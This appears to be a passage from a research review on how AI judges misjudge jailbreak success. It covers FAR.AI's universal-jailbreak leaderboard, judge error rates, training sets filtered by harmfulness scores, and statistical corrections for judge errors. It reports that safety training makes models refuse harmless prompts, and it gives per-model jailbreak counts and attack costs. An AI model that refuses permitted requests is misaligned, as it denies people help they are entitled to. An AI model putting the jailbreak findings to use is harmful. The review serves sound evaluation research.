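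Each field has 72 base requests. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak for a model and field if it succeeds on at least 75% of them, or 54. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than half. It tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests under the same rule, then ran those that passed on all 72. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, describes a universal jailbreak as a reusable key rather than a lucky one-off.

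| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

With the same requests and judge, 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one field, compared with 77% of the expert-built ones. The choice of attacks can therefore change a result greatly. Including a random pool lets readers see how many attacks the team tried as well as how many worked.

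A language model (GPT-5.4-mini) gives each answer three scores from 0 to 1 for how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how many items it contains from a list of harmful details specific to that request. An answer is flagged only if it scores at least 0.75 on each of the first two and at least 0.5 on the third. Requiring all three reduces false flags but misses more harmful answers.

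The team collected answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek model, discarded those the compliance scorer rated too low, and extracted the lists of details from the rest. An answer that reaches the same harmful goal by a different route may therefore score lower than it should.

### How often FAR.AI's judge missed a success

Members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers. The judge's labels matched theirs on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful, and missed 23.6% of the successful ones overall and 33% of those in biology.

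The final labels favour the judge slightly. After the first round of labelling, the team rechecked only the 84 answers on which the judge and the label disagreed. The reviewers couldn't see the judge's verdict, but any label they changed then matched it. They changed 18, which lowered the judge's miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and its false positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. Nobody rechecked the other 516 answers, and the label and the judge may both have been wrong on some of them.

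Which answers were labelled probably matters more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the two models that attacks had often broken in early runs, the team labelled roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. The published counts imply that 28% of the unflagged answers were successful jailbreaks. If these proportions hold and the judge flags 10% of answers in ordinary use, it misses about 72% of successful jailbreaks and has a false positive rate below 0.5%. The real share of flagged answers may be higher than 10%, but the published miss rate is too low whenever that share is below half.

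Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have found more jailbreaks than they counted. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models, because the judge's error rates were similar for each. However, they could compare how often the judge missed successful jailbreaks only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because the labelled answers from the two more robust models contained none.

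### Which errors the 75% rule stops

Under FAR.AI's rule, an attack that never works counts as successful only if the judge wrongly flags the responses to at least 54 of 72 requests, whereas one false flag is enough under an any-of-K rule. If the judge's errors are independent, this would happen less than once in 100 million tries, even at the 37.9% false positive rate the MLCommons developers reported. FAR.AI can therefore search through 1,500 attacks without accumulating false successes from chance errors.

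The results for plain requests suggest that such errors are rare. The team sent each request ten times without an attack and counted it as passing if any answer passed the judge. At a false positive rate of 2.3% per answer, about 21% of requests would pass even if the model never helped. Outside biology, the provider blocked almost no requests before Gemini 3.1 Pro could respond, so about 60 of those 288 requests should have passed at that rate, but only one did. As with the MLCommons benchmark, the judge's false positive rate appears to be lower on ordinary refusals than on the answers that people labelled.

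The rule does not protect against errors caused by the attack itself. The team applies the same attack to all 72 requests, so if the attack makes a model write in a style that the judge overrates, the judge can make the same error every time. An attack that produced confident but wrong instructions might also pass, because neither the judge nor the human labellers checked accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the strongest models less capable. They also argue that the differences between models are too large for inaccurate answers to explain.

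Missed successes distort selection more under the 75% rule. If the judge misses 23.6% of them, an attack that works on every request will average a measured success rate of 76.4% and pass only about two times in three. An attack that works on 90% of requests will average about 69% and usually fail. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a perfect attack would pass only about one time in 12.

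The tests found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models in the table. The judge's misses may partly explain this, but there is also good evidence of real protection. Providers blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered. Tests with the same judge found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, so the judge can detect them.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field. In the technical report, however, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one field.

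### Base requests that aren't harmful

A success rate can also be wrong because the base requests are harmless, as with the ten political requests discussed earlier. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly permissible. Most are questions about whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, and don't name a campaign. Agreeing to help and asking for details does not yet violate the policy.

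The same published set has 160 requests in 16 categories. Its adult-content category includes a request for tips on using dating apps and a question about how paid websites handle subscriptions. When the 160 requests were sent without a jailbreak, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 31% and 52%, depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. A reader can't tell from such figures alone whether the models are unsafe or the requests are harmless.

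Chouldechova and colleagues also object to comparing ASRs between categories, because the requests in one may be harder to refuse than those in another. The MLCommons screen reduces this problem by selecting requests with similar numbers of unsafe verdicts in every hazard, but the unsafe rates on plain requests still ranged from 1.56% to 20.31%.

The screen isn't a reliable filter for harmless requests either. An accurate judge would give a harmless request no unsafe verdicts, so it would drop out, but two false flags would move it to the top of the ranking, and only the two human reviewers could then remove it. Comparing plain and attacked versions of the same request limits the effect of these errors, because a harmless request flagged in both versions raises both unsafe rates but cancels out of the resilience gap.

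FAR.AI's team tried to confirm that its 360 requests were harmful before using them. Half are technical questions that don't state a harmful purpose, and two outside experts rated each of these. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the knowledge often has legitimate uses too. The team didn't have experts rate the other half, which state their purpose more openly.

The team also asked the four models in the table whether each request was harmful, and recorded a yes in all but one of 1,440 cases. It counted a blocked or refused question as a yes, which weakens this evidence. In the more informative tests without an attack, only 17 of the same 1,440 combinations of model and request produced a success in ten tries, so the models weren't answering many of the requests as ordinary questions.

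Timm and colleagues gave doubtful requests as one reason for the 75% threshold. If ten of a field's 72 requests were harmless and the judge always counted the answers to them as successes, an attack would still have to work on 44 of the other 62 (71%) to reach the threshold. The same ten requests could raise an ordinary attack success rate by up to 14 percentage points.

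## Training sets filtered by harmfulness scores

Judge errors that distort a benchmark's published numbers can also change how a model behaves if they enter its training set. Developers build training data from harmfulness scores mainly by labeling examples for a safety classifier, choosing answers that a model should learn to avoid, or keeping only the prompts on which a jailbreak worked.

### Keeping the prompts on which a jailbreak worked

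A model that refuses a plain request has already produced a suitable reply to the jailbroken version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used this idea at Google DeepMind to build training data from a model's own answers:

1. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and applied several jailbreaks to each.
2. The target model answered the plain and the jailbroken versions.
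3. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one.
4. They trained the model to give its own refusal in reply to the jailbroken prompt.

The filter left between 830 and 1,330 cases, depending on how readily the starting model refused. The paper doesn't name the judge that sorted the answers or say how many cases there were before the filter, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

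The effect of a judge's error depends on which answer it misjudges. If the judge labels a harmful answer to the plain request as a refusal, the model trains to give that answer to the jailbroken prompt too. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method can make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered the data to avoid this. If the judge misses a harmful answer to the jailbroken prompt, the training set omits that case. If it wrongly flags a harmless answer to the jailbroken prompt, the model learns to refuse a prompt it had answered harmlessly. This does little damage when the plain request is harmful, but when the request is harmless and the model had needlessly refused it, training spreads that refusal to more wordings.

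On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because Irpan and colleagues compared the original and trained models on requests that were not used in the filter. The trained model also answered fewer harmless prompts, which the researchers attribute partly to how they chose the learning rate. They had added no data to counter this effect.

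Filtering by a model's own failures makes the data specific to that model, since another model may fail on different prompts and phrase its refusals differently. To test whether fresh data matters, Irpan and colleagues also trained models on answers from the previous generation of models. The table gives ASRs on ClearHarm and on WildGuardTest, a human-labelled test set. It also gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts from two other sets that each model answered.

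| Model | Training answers | ClearHarm ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 89% | 51% | 90% | 98% |
| | Its own | 34% | 20% | 86% | 92% |
| | Older model's | 4% | 19% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76% | 56% | 93% | 97% |
| | Its own | 11% | 18% | 93% | 89% |
| | Older model's | 6% | 17% | 83% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 68% | 47% | 90% | 98% |
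| | Its own | 3% | 8% | 78% | 73% |
| | Older model's | 11% | 14% | 83% | 88% |

For each model, the kind of answers that lowered the ASR more also led to more refusals of harmless prompts, so the two kinds of data may differ mainly in how strongly they train a model to refuse. *More is Less* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for a model's own answers, which protected against jailbreaks better than data that mixed in answers from other models. Neither study isolates the effect of the prompt filter.

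### Labels for safety classifiers

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents WildGuardMix, a dataset built to train WildGuard, one of the judges in the rewriting tests described earlier. The researchers had several models answer synthetic prompts, with an added instruction to comply or refuse. GPT-4 labelled the results, and the researchers recategorized answers that didn't match the instruction. They sampled 35,642 prompt-answer pairs from this pool. With other sources added, the training set has 86,759 items, more than half of them prompts without an answer.

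People checked 500 of GPT-4's labels and agreed with 95% of those for refusal and 92% of those for whether the prompt was harmful, but only 82% of those for whether the answer was harmful. At the 82% rate, people would dispute the answer's harm label in about 6,400 of the 35,642 pairs. GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong on all of these, because the people who labelled WildGuardTest also often disagreed with each other about whether answers were harmful (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50).

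Poorly labelled examples can still be useful. WildGuard's training set includes 1,888 prompts from real users, labelled by OpenAI's moderation tool, which had an F1 of only 12% for harmful prompts on WildGuardTest. Yet when Rao and colleagues left these prompts out, WildGuard's average F1 on public tests of harmful prompts fell from 86.1% to 83.9%, apparently because the variety of real prompts outweighed the bad labels.

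*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 human labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 55% of the labels are "unsafe". People labelled answers whether or not a judge would have flagged them, so a judge's failures to detect harm couldn't affect the labels. The labels are still noisy, since the crowdworkers agreed on only 82% of them.

Human-labeled datasets can also depend on a particular model. All 30,207 answers in the first release of BeaverTails came from one small model, Alpaca-7B. When Rao and colleagues tested the classifier trained on BeaverTails, it had an F1 of 90% on BeaverTails answers and 58% on HarmBench answers. Different definitions of harm may account for part of that gap.

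Some developers use judges to clean existing labels. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) drops an example if it is labelled "unsafe" but a panel of language models doesn't find it unsafe. This removes labelling mistakes, but also the harmful examples that judges miss, which are the most useful for training a new classifier. In *Protect* (2025), a stronger model changed about 21% of the labels, mostly on items that, according to the paper, had been wrongly marked as violations. The new classifier will flag less harmless text if the stronger model was right, but if it was wrong, the classifier has been trained to pass harmful text.

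### Judges trained on another judge's labels

Souly and colleagues trained the small version of StrongREJECT, which scored the answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, on labels from a larger judge. They spent about $500 to have GPT-4 Turbo label 24,720 answers using the StrongREJECT rubric. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on 14,896 of these and kept 2,000 for validation. They dropped some answers with the lowest score so that harmless ones wouldn't dominate. Judging from the counts, they dropped about 7,800, nearly a third of the total.

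On requests that were not in its training data, the small judge had a mean absolute error of 0.084 against human labels, close to the 0.077 for the rubric run on GPT-4o-mini. The gap was wider on answers that people considered at least partly harmful, where the errors were 0.244 and 0.196.

Dropping harmless answers raises the proportion of harmful ones in the training data. A classifier trained on this data may flag too many answers as harmful when harmful answers are rare, which could partly explain the low precision in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. However, the small judge's scores on the human-labelled set were slightly too low on average, and no published study compares it with the same judge trained without this balancing.

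Testing a judge on labels from the same model that labelled its training data would hide inherited errors, because a judge that copied every mistake would get a perfect score. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts for a set of small classifiers, then tested the classifiers on 6,361 prompts labelled independently. They also overrode Llama Guard 3's "safe" labels on prompts from collections that contain only harmful requests, which corrected some of its mistakes.

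On 600 harmless prompts, one of the students wrongly flagged 3.8% and the teacher 4.8%. The difference is about six prompts and may be due to chance, but copying the teacher clearly didn't greatly increase this student's false alarms. The teacher still did better on ordinary, non-adversarial prompts. The study doesn't report whether students repeat their teacher's particular mistakes, though they did in all 30 teacher-student pairs in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a particle physics paper.

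### Random errors and consistent errors

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) measured how label errors affect a trained safety classifier. Na randomly flipped a share of the labels in a public training set of 127,465 examples and tested two small classifiers on public benchmarks.

| Labels flipped | F1, ModernBERT (395M parameters) | F1, T5 (220M parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
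| 10% | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| 30% | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The larger classifier lost only 2.5 points with 30% of its labels wrong. Random errors do limited damage because most labels remain correct. With 30% of labels flipped at random, harmful text is still labeled "harmful" 70% of the time, and harmless text is labeled "harmful" 30% of the time. A classifier that learns these frequencies and uses a 50% threshold classifies both correctly.

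A judge's errors can be consistent. If a judge labels every harmful answer written as a story "harmless", more data labeled by that judge reinforces the mistake. Na's figures for random label flips therefore probably understate the damage that the same number of judge errors would do. No published experiment appears to compare the two by training one harmfulness classifier on data with random label flips and another on data with an equal number of real judge errors.

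### Teaching a model which answers to avoid

Developers can also train a model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. Irpan and colleagues used the model's refusal as the preferred answer and its reply to the jailbroken prompt as the one to avoid. If the judge wrongly scores a harmless reply as harmful, this training teaches the model to avoid it. After the training, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash on ClearHarm fell to 3.5%, but the model answered only 64% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

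Models trained to refuse harmful prompts can also learn to refuse harmless ones, even when the training labels are correct. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals resisted over 90% of attacks, but training also raised their refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked toxic to over 20%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the problem to cues in the harmful training examples that also occur in harmless prompts, and reduces it by adding harmless examples that contain the same cues. False positives would work against this remedy because harmless examples mislabeled as harmful would be paired with refusals.

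Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. The model samples several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters this way and varied the judge and the form of the reward. The main judge, a commercial system called Jev, returns the probability that an answer is harmful, and the basic reward was 1 minus that probability. Before training, Jev confidently rated 30 of the 267 harmful answers in WildGuardTest as harmless, and it did not confidently rate any harmless answer as harmful.

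The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with two training runs per reward. "Missed harm" is the share of answers to harmful prompts that the training judge passed with high confidence but a second judge, Qwen3Guard, labeled unsafe. The last column gives refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Reward on harmful prompts | HarmBench ASR | Missed harm during training | Harmless prompts refused |
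|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29% | | 29% |
| Jev's probability | 4%, 15% | Fell | 26%, 16% |
| Jev's yes or no | 16%, 17% | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points | 9%, 24% |
| Jev's probability, with unsure cases sent to GPT-4o-mini | 2%, 10% | Rose slightly, within noise | 50%, 39% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4%, 6% | Flat | 59%, 20% |

Converting Jev's probability to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 increased missed harm, although the benchmark ASR still fell. One likely reason is that an answer just below the threshold earns the full reward, so training does nothing to improve it. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where scores from another judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant change. No human labeled the answers from these runs.

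False positives can make a trained model refuse more harmless prompts. In a human-labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini flagged 58% of the harmless answers among the cases Jev was unsure about, and Llama refused many more harmless prompts when GPT-4o-mini's judgments of such cases were used in its training. Results for the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, were inconsistent, with refusals rising from 48% to 74% in one run and falling from 77% to 18% in the other.

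### Experiments that vary the filter

The yes-or-no reward allows a comparison of two ways of using a score, but it doesn't show where to set a filter's threshold. *STAR-1* (2025) gives closer evidence by comparing models trained on 1,000 safety examples that a language model scored highly with models trained on 1,000 that it gave middling scores. Training on the middling examples led to an 11.9% lower safety rate. However, the scores measured how good each example was for training, not how harmful an answer was.

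*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) selected for difficulty. It sampled four verdicts on each WildGuardMix prompt from a trained classifier, then added extra copies of the items the classifier tended to get wrong to the training set. Performance rose by 0.5%. Items that a classifier gets wrong are also more likely to be mislabelled, which may have limited the gain.

The best-designed comparison of score cutoffs comes from work on agents that use websites. *WebSTAR* (2025) filtered training steps at five cutoffs but kept 100,000 steps each time, so a stricter cutoff didn't also mean less data. The trained agent's success rate was 30% at a cutoff of 2 and between 40% and 43% at cutoffs from 4 to 8. Filtering helped even though the grader agreed with a person on only 73 of 100 steps. No one seems to have published a similar comparison for a harmfulness filter in which people grade the trained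 model's answers.

### When one judge filters the data and grades the result

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper about search systems, calls it circularity when an evaluator's output has already shaped the system under test. Suppose a target model gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 jailbroken prompts, 80 as plain instructions and 20 as stories, and the judge flags all the instructions but none of the stories. Training the model on the judge's verdicts then turns the 80 instructions into refusals. The measured attack success rate falls from 8% to 0%, while the true rate falls from 10% to 2%. If training had turned 20 of the 80 into stories instead, the measured rate would still be 0%, but the true rate would be 4%.

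WildGuard's evaluation is partly circular, because GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data and also graded one of its tests. In that test, using WildGuard as a filter cut a model's attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%. If GPT-4 tends to mistake some harmful answers for refusals, WildGuard could have learned to let them through, and GPT-4 would then count them as safe in the test. Rao and colleagues also tested WildGuard against human labels, which is better evidence. However, they rechecked the WildGuardTest labels that GPT-4 disagreed with, which may favour GPT-4 and classifiers trained on its labels.

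Irpan and colleagues used a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade all their models, including the trained versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They checked 80 of its verdicts on harmful requests and 104 on harmless ones, and agreed with 91% and 79% respectively. They drew both samples from prompts where the judge gave different verdicts on two trained models. These cases were harder than average, but they excluded any prompt where the judge missed harm in both models' answers, which is the error hidden by using a model to grade versions of itself.

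A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed before training, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, the expected number would be about three. Judges used for grading can also disagree. With WildGuard as the reward, the attack success rate was lower according to HarmBench's classifier, but the average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.018 to 0.046 in one run and 0.031 in the other. Missed harm, as judged by gpt-oss-120b, also rose in both runs, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one. Most of the answers behind this rise opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such answers as unsafe.

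Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from the end of two runs trained on Jev's probability. Of the answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13% had a final human label of "harmful", so Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated the harm Jev missed. In the whole sample, people labelled ten of Jev's confident passes harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one. All ten may be borderline, because the two annotators agreed only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.21) and never both called the same confident pass harmful.

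## Statistical corrections and how they perform

With some human labels, researchers can correct an attack success rate (ASR) for the judge's errors. The simplest correction needs only the judge's precision. The most dependable ones need people to label a random sample of the study's own answers, including ones the judge didn't flag. All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct.

### Multiplying by precision

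Gao recommends multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, which is also the correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. For the HarmBench classifier, Gao's published figures imply these counts:

| | People: harmful | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 263 | 52 |
| Judge: harmless | 7 | 274 |

The precision is 263 out of 315, or 83.5%, so a measured one-shot ASR of 30% becomes 25%.

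The result estimates the share of answers that are both flagged and truly harmful, so it leaves out harmful answers the judge missed. This omission hardly matters for this classifier, but Gao warns that the method can't correct for a judge's low recall. The prompted Qwen2.5-7B judge flagged 8.4% of the same answers, and multiplying by its precision gives 7.9%, even further from the true 45%.

Precision also falls as the share of harmful answers falls, so the corrected figure of 25% will be too high if the new study's share is below the 45% in Gao's set. The method works better when the precision comes from the study's own flagged answers, as it did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The result is then a lower bound on the true one-shot rate.

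### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that uses both of the test's error rates. It solves the one-shot identity for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In Gao's data, recall is 263/270, or 0.974, and the false positive rate is 52/326, or 0.160. Correcting a measured ASR of 30% with these rates gives (0.300 − 0.160) / (0.974 − 0.160), or about 17%.

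This is lower than the 25% from the precision method because the two methods assume that different things stay the same. If 17% of the answers are harmful, the judge rightly flags about 17% of all answers and wrongly flags another 13%. Its precision is then 56%, not 83.5%.

At a measured ASR of 10%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is −7%. It is negative because the measured rate is below the judge's false positive rate of 16%, and the judge should flag about 16% of answers even from a perfectly safe model. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative estimate can arise when the error rates come from data that don't match the study. It can also arise by chance. With 100 requests, a perfectly safe model would get a measured rate of 10% or less about 6% of the time, but with 1,000 requests this would almost never happen.

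Refusals are again a likely cause. If refusals make up half of the new study's harmless answers and the judge never flags them, the false positive rate falls to 8%, and the two estimates rise from 17% and −7% to 25% and 2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when the base rate changes, provided that recall and the false positive rate don't. In jailbreak studies that condition will often fail. When an attack works less often, the target model usually refuses more often, which lowers the false positive rate as well as the base rate. In an extreme case, correcting the MLCommons benchmark's 18.65% rate under attack with its developers' error rates would give about −42%.

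Lee and colleagues truncate their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, which is reasonable for an interval. But when a study reports a negative estimate as zero, readers lose the best evidence that its error rates are wrong.

The correction also magnifies noise, because it divides any error in the measured rate by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. J is 0.81 for the HarmBench classifier, and the 95% interval around the 17% estimate is about 12 points either way with 100 requests and 5 points with 1,000. For Gao's weakest judge, Qwen2.5-3B, J is only 0.05, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 19-point error in the estimate.

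Errors in the estimated error rates can also distort the corrected rate, especially when the true rate is low. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The false positive rate comes from a separate study in which one of 32 uninfected people tested positive. The corrected figure would be 5.7% if nobody in that study had tested positive, and below zero if two people had.

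### Adding a labelled sample from the same study

Another group of methods doesn't rely on judge error rates measured on other datasets. Suppose a study has 10,000 answers, of which the judge flags 30%, and people label 200 chosen at random. In that sample, the judge flags 64 answers (32%) and people label 38 as harmful (19%), so the judge's rate is 13 percentage points too high. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts this gap from the judge's rate on all the answers, which gives 17%.

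A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The sample happened to contain slightly too many flagged answers, 32% instead of 30%, so the formula adjusts the estimate downwards. If λ is 1, the formula gives ordinary PPI, and if λ is 0, the judge has no effect. Researchers choose the λ that minimizes the variance. Here that is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 17.9%.

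Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive an estimator from the efficient influence function (EIF), a tool for finding the most precise estimator that the data allow. For yes-or-no verdicts it reduces to something simple:

estimate = share flagged × harmful share of the flagged + share unflagged × harmful share of the unflagged

If 36 of the 64 flagged answers in the sample and 2 of the 136 unflagged ones are harmful, this estimator also gives 17.9%. Its first term is the precision correction, and its second adds the harmful answers the judge missed. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent to this estimator in large samples.

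These methods don't assume that the judge's errors follow any pattern, but they need a random sample of the answers under study. The table shows the results of applying Gao's labels to other studies instead. The first results column covers Gao's own set, where the judge flagged 53% of the answers.

| Correction | What has to stay the same | Measured 53% | Measured 30% | Measured 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
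| Precision | Precision | 44% | 25% | 8% |
| EIF | Harmful share of flagged and of unflagged answers | 45% | 27% | 11% |
| PPI | Gap between the judge's rate and the human rate | 45% | 22% | 2% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Recall and false positive rate | 45% | 17% | −7% |

On Gao's set, the last three corrections recover the true rate of 45%. Their estimates differ more as the measured rate moves further from 53%, and the judge's verdicts can't show which is right.

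### How the estimators perform in tests

Chen and colleagues simulated studies of 2,000 answers, with 20, 100 or 200 human labels drawn at random and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. The 90% intervals from all the corrected estimators contained the true rate about 90% of the time or more, while those based on the raw rate usually missed it. PPI++ and EIF had the narrowest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. Rogan-Gladen was noticeably biased with 20 labels, and its intervals were about ten times as wide as EIF's when the judge was right only 60% of the time.

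They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They kept 10% of the votes as human labels and repeated the random split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and EIF contained the true rate close to 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true rate but were almost useless, at 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

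The judges contributed little in this test, however. Each split had only 41 to 49 human labels, and an ordinary interval based on those labels alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so PPI++ and EIF could gain little information from the judges, although they avoided the harm that a bad judge does to Rogan-Gladen estimates.

Lee and colleagues test whether using a judge improves on human labels alone. Given a fixed number of human labels, researchers can either use them to measure the judge's error rates and correct its estimate of the success rate, or estimate the success rate directly from the labels. On Chatbot Arena, the direct estimate was more precise than the corrected estimate for all seven judges they tested. In an easier comparison, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that its corrected estimate was more precise.

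Their formula implies that, for a judge equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, Rogan-Gladen cannot beat direct labelling at any true rate unless the judge is right more than 85% of the time. At a true rate of 10%, the judge has to be right about 93% of the time. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, Rogan-Gladen beats direct labelling only if the true rate is above about 21%, even with unlimited judged answers. If a target model rarely gives harmful answers, it is therefore better for people to label that model's answers than to calibrate the judge. PPI++ doesn't have this problem in large samples, because λ falls towards zero when the judge is uninformative.

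The two papers assume different sources of labels, which is why they seem to recommend different estimators. Chen and colleagues draw labels at random from the study itself and prove that PPI is then more precise than Rogan-Gladen. Lee and colleagues also consider labels from a set with a different base rate. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the study and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. PPI and the EIF-type estimator became biased, while Rogan-Gladen did not. But the simulation held the judge's error rates constant, an assumption that refusals tend to violate.

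### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Maximum likelihood is another way to combine the two kinds of labels. It estimates the true rate, recall and false positive rate by finding the values that make the observed labels most probable. Chen and colleagues found that this performs about as well as PPI++. With few labels, though, it can produce implausible error rates.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prevent this by restricting recall and the false positive rate to plausible ranges, which are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled sample. For example, if people find 20 harmful answers and the judge flags 18 of them, recall has to lie between about 0.78 and 0.94. More labels narrow the range.

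The method was tested on SafeRLHF, a dataset of model answers with safety labels, using Alpaca-7B as the target model and Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. Its mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods, equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately did better, reducing the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. On a set of toxic comments, the original method reduced the error by up to 9% and the grouped version by up to 23%.

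The method trades some bias for lower variance. If researchers fix the error rates at wrong values, the resulting bias remains however many answers they collect. A mistake in the false positive rate matters most when harmful answers are rare. When 10% of answers are truly harmful, it biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal mistake in recall. Bounds borrowed from another study could therefore distort the estimate as much as borrowed error rates. Shen and colleagues' theory covers fixed values but not ranges calculated from the same labels used in the estimate, so the evidence for the practical version comes from experiments.

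### Separate error rates for each target model and attack

Researchers can use fewer labels by measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every target model, but this can make comparisons between models less accurate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally safe models, A and B, have measured rates of 46% and 60%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% for A and 73% for B, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23.

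Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using shared error rates for two models can reverse their comparison. On biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
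|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the raw result much worse and put the confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but it overstated the lead and its interval just missed the true value. With such a poor judge, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled sample, so any quirk in that sample affects the estimate.

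Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models to check whether they can safely share error rates. A difference near zero isn't enough to justify sharing. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were almost equal. In the example of models A and B, J is exactly 0.60 for both, but recall and the false positive rate are each 14 points higher on B. Researchers should therefore compare recall and the false positive rate separately.

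A judge's error rates can also depend on the subject of the request. Timm and colleagues found that FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 7.6% of failed attacks in chemistry but less than 3% in every other field. Its miss rate in cyber was 11%, about a third of its rate in biology.

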